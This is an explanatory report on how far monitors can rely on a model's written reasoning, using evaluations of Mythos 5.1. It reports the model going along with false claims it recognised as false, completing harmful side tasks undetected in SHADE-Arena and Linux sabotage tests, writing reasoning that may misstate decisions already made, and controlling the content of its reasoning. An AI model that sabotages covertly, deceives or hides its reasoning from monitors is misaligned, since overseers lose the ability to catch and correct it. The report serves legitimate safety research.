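Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it can help a monitor see an interaction. Written steps break a long parity into a series of small XORs, and they might similarly show which conditions led a model to a decision. In one test, system prompts pushed Mythos 5.1 to endorse false claims, such as that the Moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claim as false but went along because of the instructions and its belief that the answer would do little harm. The answer alone would not have revealed this combination.

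Sabotage experiments suggest that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor but doesn't let it catch everything. In SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and in 16% to 17% when it could. These figures come from the prompts that worked best for the model in each condition, so they are closer to a worst case than to ordinary behavior.

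The model didn't need much reasoning for these tasks. In a similar test on real Linux machines, it succeeded undetected in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it. When a prompt limited it to one short sentence per turn, it still completed the harmful task about half the time, though the monitor caught many of these attempts. A monitor can't rely on written steps to reveal a computation that the model can do within its layers.

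Written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its decision. In some transcripts from the September audit, the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already decided to. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the descriptions can also be wrong.

Anthropic's behavioral audit has a score for "unfaithful thinking" that is high when a model's reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only its answers. The score doesn't measure whether the reasoning shows how the model reached those answers, because a model could get a low score by giving the same false explanation in its reasoning and its answers.

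Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to follow instructions about its reasoning while answering difficult questions, such as avoiding a certain keyword, it did so more reliably than all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. If a model's decision depends on two conditions and its reasoning omits one, a reader will see a simple rule instead of an interaction. An auditor can check by changing the omitted condition, but first has to suspect that it matters.
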